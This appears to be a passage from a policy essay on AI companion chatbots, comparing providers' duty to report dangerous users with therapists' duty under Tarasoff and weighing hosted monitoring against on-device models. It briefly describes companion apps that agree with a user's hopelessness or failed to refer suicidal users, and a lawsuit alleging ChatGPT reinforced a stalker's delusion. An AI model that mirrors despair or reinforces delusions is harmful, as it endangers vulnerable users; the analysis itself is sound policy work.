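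The report to the FBI may have saved the woman's life. However, the man had also sent her photographs of the weapons and kept calling and texting her, so she might have gone to the police without OpenAI's help. A victim is much less likely to get a warning when the attacker confides only in a chatbot.

Monitoring doesn't guarantee protection. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a stalking victim is suing OpenAI and claims the company knew her stalker was dangerous.

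### What the law asks of therapists

Therapists have faced a similar conflict for decades. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a woman. He didn't name Tatiana Tarasoff, but she was easy to identify. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request, then released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior stopped any further attempt to confine him, and nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar killed her in October, and her parents sued.

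The majority in the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) ruled that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The hospital's staff had told the police, but the court let the victim's parents argue that this wasn't enough. The court accepted that therapists would sometimes give unnecessary warnings, but said they should disclose a confidence only when necessary to protect others, and reveal as little as possible.

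Two judges objected to different parts of the ruling. Justice Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predict violence, since such predictions are unreliable and nobody can say what a therapist should have foreseen. Justice Clark rejected the duty altogether, arguing that it would increase violence because dangerous people would avoid treatment, say less or lose trust in their therapist.

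In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents sued a psychiatrist for not telling them that their daughter was suicidal before she died of an overdose. The California Court of Appeal declined to extend the *Tarasoff* rule to suicide, partly because disclosure could discourage people from seeking treatment. A psychiatrist could still be liable for failing to take proper care of the patient, and may choose to break confidence when a patient's life is in danger.

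In 1985 California limited therapists' duty to warn or protect to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Therapists now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that only permit therapists to act.

### How far a provider resembles a therapist

The founder of OpenAI has compared conversations with AI to therapy, where the law protects confidentiality. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington replied that this protection doesn't necessarily apply when harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026).

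| | Therapist | Provider of a hosted companion | Publisher of a local companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it learns of danger | The patient talks about it | Software scans chats and staff read a few | It usually doesn't |
| Who judges the danger | A trained professional who can question the patient | Reviewers, who usually can't question the user | Software, if the app includes it |
| Duty to keep secrets | Legal and professional | Mainly its own privacy promises | It has no chats to reveal |
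| Duty to put the person's interests first | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |
| Number of people | Usually dozens | Up to a billion | Often unknown |

Like a therapist, a provider hears things that people tell nobody else and may be able to prevent a death. But *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that a chatbot has no general legal duty to act in the user's best interests and could favour an advertiser instead.

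Reviewers at an AI company also have less information than clinicians do. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* examined 229 warnings from 1987 to 1989. Half came from psychiatric hospitals and 22% from crisis clinics, where staff could usually talk to the patient.

Lior argues that courts could impose a narrow duty to protect on providers more easily than they did on therapists, because providers owe users less confidentiality. But Cheon and colleagues argue that companies need stricter conditions before telling the police anything, because users lack the protections they would have with a therapist. They propose that a person should use facts in the conversation to confirm a risk of serious harm, that the company should share only what is necessary, and that users should know the criteria in advance. In their view, the danger should normally be imminent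 and its target identifiable, with an exception for concrete preparations such as buying a weapon.

They compared these conditions with 27 public documents from six American AI companies. Only OpenAI said that a person decides whether to make a referral. None of the six required an identifiable target or promised to tell the user afterwards. OpenAI's safety notice limits referrals to threats against others, much as the law does for therapists, but its privacy policy allows wider sharing with governments.

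*Tarasoff* gives only limited support for reading companion chats. Its duty covers danger that a therapist learns of, or should recognise, while treating a patient, and doesn't require therapists to search their patients' diaries. A hosted provider that has already identified a threat is in a similar position to Poddar's psychologist, as OpenAI arguably was before the Tumbler Ridge attack. The publisher of a local companion doesn't receive the chats, so it wouldn't learn of a threat made in them.

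Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to avoid monitoring so that they can't be blamed for what they know, although courts would probably reject deliberate ignorance as a defense. A publisher that moved its companion onto phones could say that it did so for privacy, and that would be hard to disprove in court.

Unlicensed counsellors may be a better comparison for suicide risk. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California declined to impose a duty on a church's pastors to refer a suicidal person to a professional. But a pastor counsels people one at a time, whereas a publisher can add a crisis line for every user at little cost.

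### Whether confidentiality protects other people

Clark's prediction has some support. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Edwards compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and found that mandatory laws raised homicide rates by 5%. Edwards's earlier paper, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013), linked such laws to about 9% more teenage suicides but found no effect among adults.

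If these estimates are right, confidentiality protects potential victims as well as patients. But a 5% increase in all homicides seems very large for laws that affect only people who might see a therapist, and comparisons between states can't show that anyone avoided treatment because of the law. Other changes in those states may explain part of the result. The effect on companion users could be smaller, since many rarely think about who might read their chats.

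### What a local companion adds to existing risks

A harmful conversation on a local companion doesn't prove that local models made the user less safe, because the user might have had a similar conversation elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues recommend estimating marginal risk, the extra risk that open-weight models create beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. They developed the idea for deliberate misuse, such as scams and cyberattacks, but it also applies to companions.

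*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out their six steps. For a suicidal adult, they might look like this:

1. **Define the threat.** A local companion agrees that the user's life is hopeless, and nobody else finds out.
2. **Assess the risk without local models.** The user could talk to a hosted companion, search for methods, join a forum or tell nobody.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** A hosted service may alert a contact, a search engine may show a helpline, and other people on a forum may notice.
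4. **Look for evidence of extra harm.** No published study appears to compare similar users of hosted and local companions.
5. **Consider how hard it is to defend against.** A publisher can add a crisis detector to a finished app, but nobody can require one on a companion that the user assembled.
6. **State what is uncertain.** The result depends on what the user would otherwise have done and whether intervention helps.

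A local model probably adds little to the risk that someone will find a suicide method, because search engines and forums already provide such information. It could add more to the risk of suicide by agreeing, every night for months, with someone who feels hopeless. Search engines don't do that, and people on a forum may disagree or get worried.

How safe an unmonitored companion is compared with a hosted service depends on the service. Liao, Lim and colleagues found that general assistants were far better than companion apps at referring suicidal users to help. Someone who switches from a careful assistant to a weak local model may be much worse off, but a user whose hosted companion mirrors their despair may even be safer after leaving it.

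For planned violence, the main added risk of an unmonitored companion is losing the chance that a provider will notice and tell the police. The value of that chance is unknown without data on the outcomes of OpenAI's referrals.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still don't compare open-weight models systematically with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison at release isn't enough, because users can later weaken the model's safeguards. The alternatives also change. If hosted companions become much better at helping people in crisis, the added risk of choosing a local one will grow, even if the local model stays the same.

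### Whether strict rules push people to local models

*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found frequent complaints when Character.AI or Replika seemed to tighten its limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play. Role-play was also a common topic in *Open AI in the Wild*, where 24 of 42 remarks about it were favourable. Neither study shows how many people left a hosted service for a local model.

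Moving to a less strict hosted service is easier and probably more common. In the available accounts, most users who lost a companion moved to another company. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that teenagers may choose chatbots with fewer safeguards, and points to the popularity of romantic and sexual role-play apps. The new company still stores the user's chats but may do little about danger.

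People at high risk may be especially likely to leave monitored companions. Someone who fears a police visit has a strong reason to move, and a provider that bans dangerous users forces them out. Something similar may have happened in psychiatry. In *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018) studied American states from 1981 to 2013. They found that suicides rose by 9.3% where courts could hold psychiatrists, but not other doctors, liable for a patient's suicide. They attribute the rise to psychiatrists avoiding high-risk patients. Liability for other doctors, who couldn't easily avoid such patients, reduced suicides by 10.7%.

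If strict liability makes companion providers turn away people who mention suicide, those people may end up with a companion that has no safeguards. Suppose that a stricter rule gives each high-risk user who stays a benefit *b* and does harm *c* to each one who leaves. If a share *d* leaves, the rule helps overall only when:

(1 − *d*)*b* > *dc*, or *d* < *b* / (*b* + *c*)

If the benefit to each high-risk user who stays equals the harm to each who leaves, the rule helps on balance as long as fewer than half of them leave. Researchers would have to measure *d*, the share who leave, among high-risk users, because a service could keep most of its customers and still lose most of the people the rule was meant to protect.

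### A break-even condition

A similar calculation can show when moving a companion onto a device does more harm than good. The condition is only an illustration, since nobody has measured all of its terms. Moving is a net loss when:

*p* × *m* × *g* > *e* + *f* + *w*

Here *p* is the chance of a crisis over some period, *m* is the chance that monitoring catches it, and *g* is the good that the response then does. Moving avoids three expected harms over the same period: *e* from exposure of the chats, *f* from false alarms, and *w* from the user being afraid to say some things.

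The condition assumes that both companions reply equally well and that the local one has no detector. If it does have one, only the added benefit of the provider's monitoring should count. Someone whose partner reads their phone would have to subtract that new exposure from *e*.

**An adult at low risk** has a small *p*, so the left side is small. The harm from exposure doesn't shrink with it, because a leaked chat about an affair is harmful whether or not the user ever has a crisis. Moving to a local model is therefore probably a net gain, if the model is good enough. But people can misjudge their own risk, and it can rise over time.

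For **a suicidal adult**, *p* is high, so the answer depends mostly on *m*, *g* and *w*. A call from a trusted friend may do a lot of good, but an unwanted hospital admission could make *g* negative, and then monitoring would be harmful however well it detected the crisis. This group is also likely to fear being reported the most. The condition gives no single answer here, but it favours responses the user chose in advance over ones they dread.

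A minor may benefit more from monitoring if a supportive parent receives the alert, and less, or not at all, if the parent is abusive. Current alerts miss many warning signs, which lowers *m*. Exposure may harm a minor more than an adult, because a record made at 14 could follow someone for decades. The assumption that on-device and server companions reply equally well is also least safe for minors, since a child may pick a model without safety training. Whether the child uses such a model or a well-tested app could matter more than whether the companion runs on a phone or a server.

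When a user threatens someone else, monitoring could mostly benefit the intended victim, who has no say in where the companion runs. The user can accept a risk to their own life but not to the victim's. But the judges in *Tarasoff* recognised that patients carry out few of the threats they make in therapy, so the chance of violence (*p*) may be small for someone who has only written angry words. It is much higher for someone who has also bought a gun and is following the victim.

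Monitoring is easiest to justify in that last case, but the would-be attacker chooses which companion to use. A provider can catch attackers who don't expect anyone to read their messages, or don't care, but one who plans carefully can avoid monitoring by downloading a model and running it on their own device.
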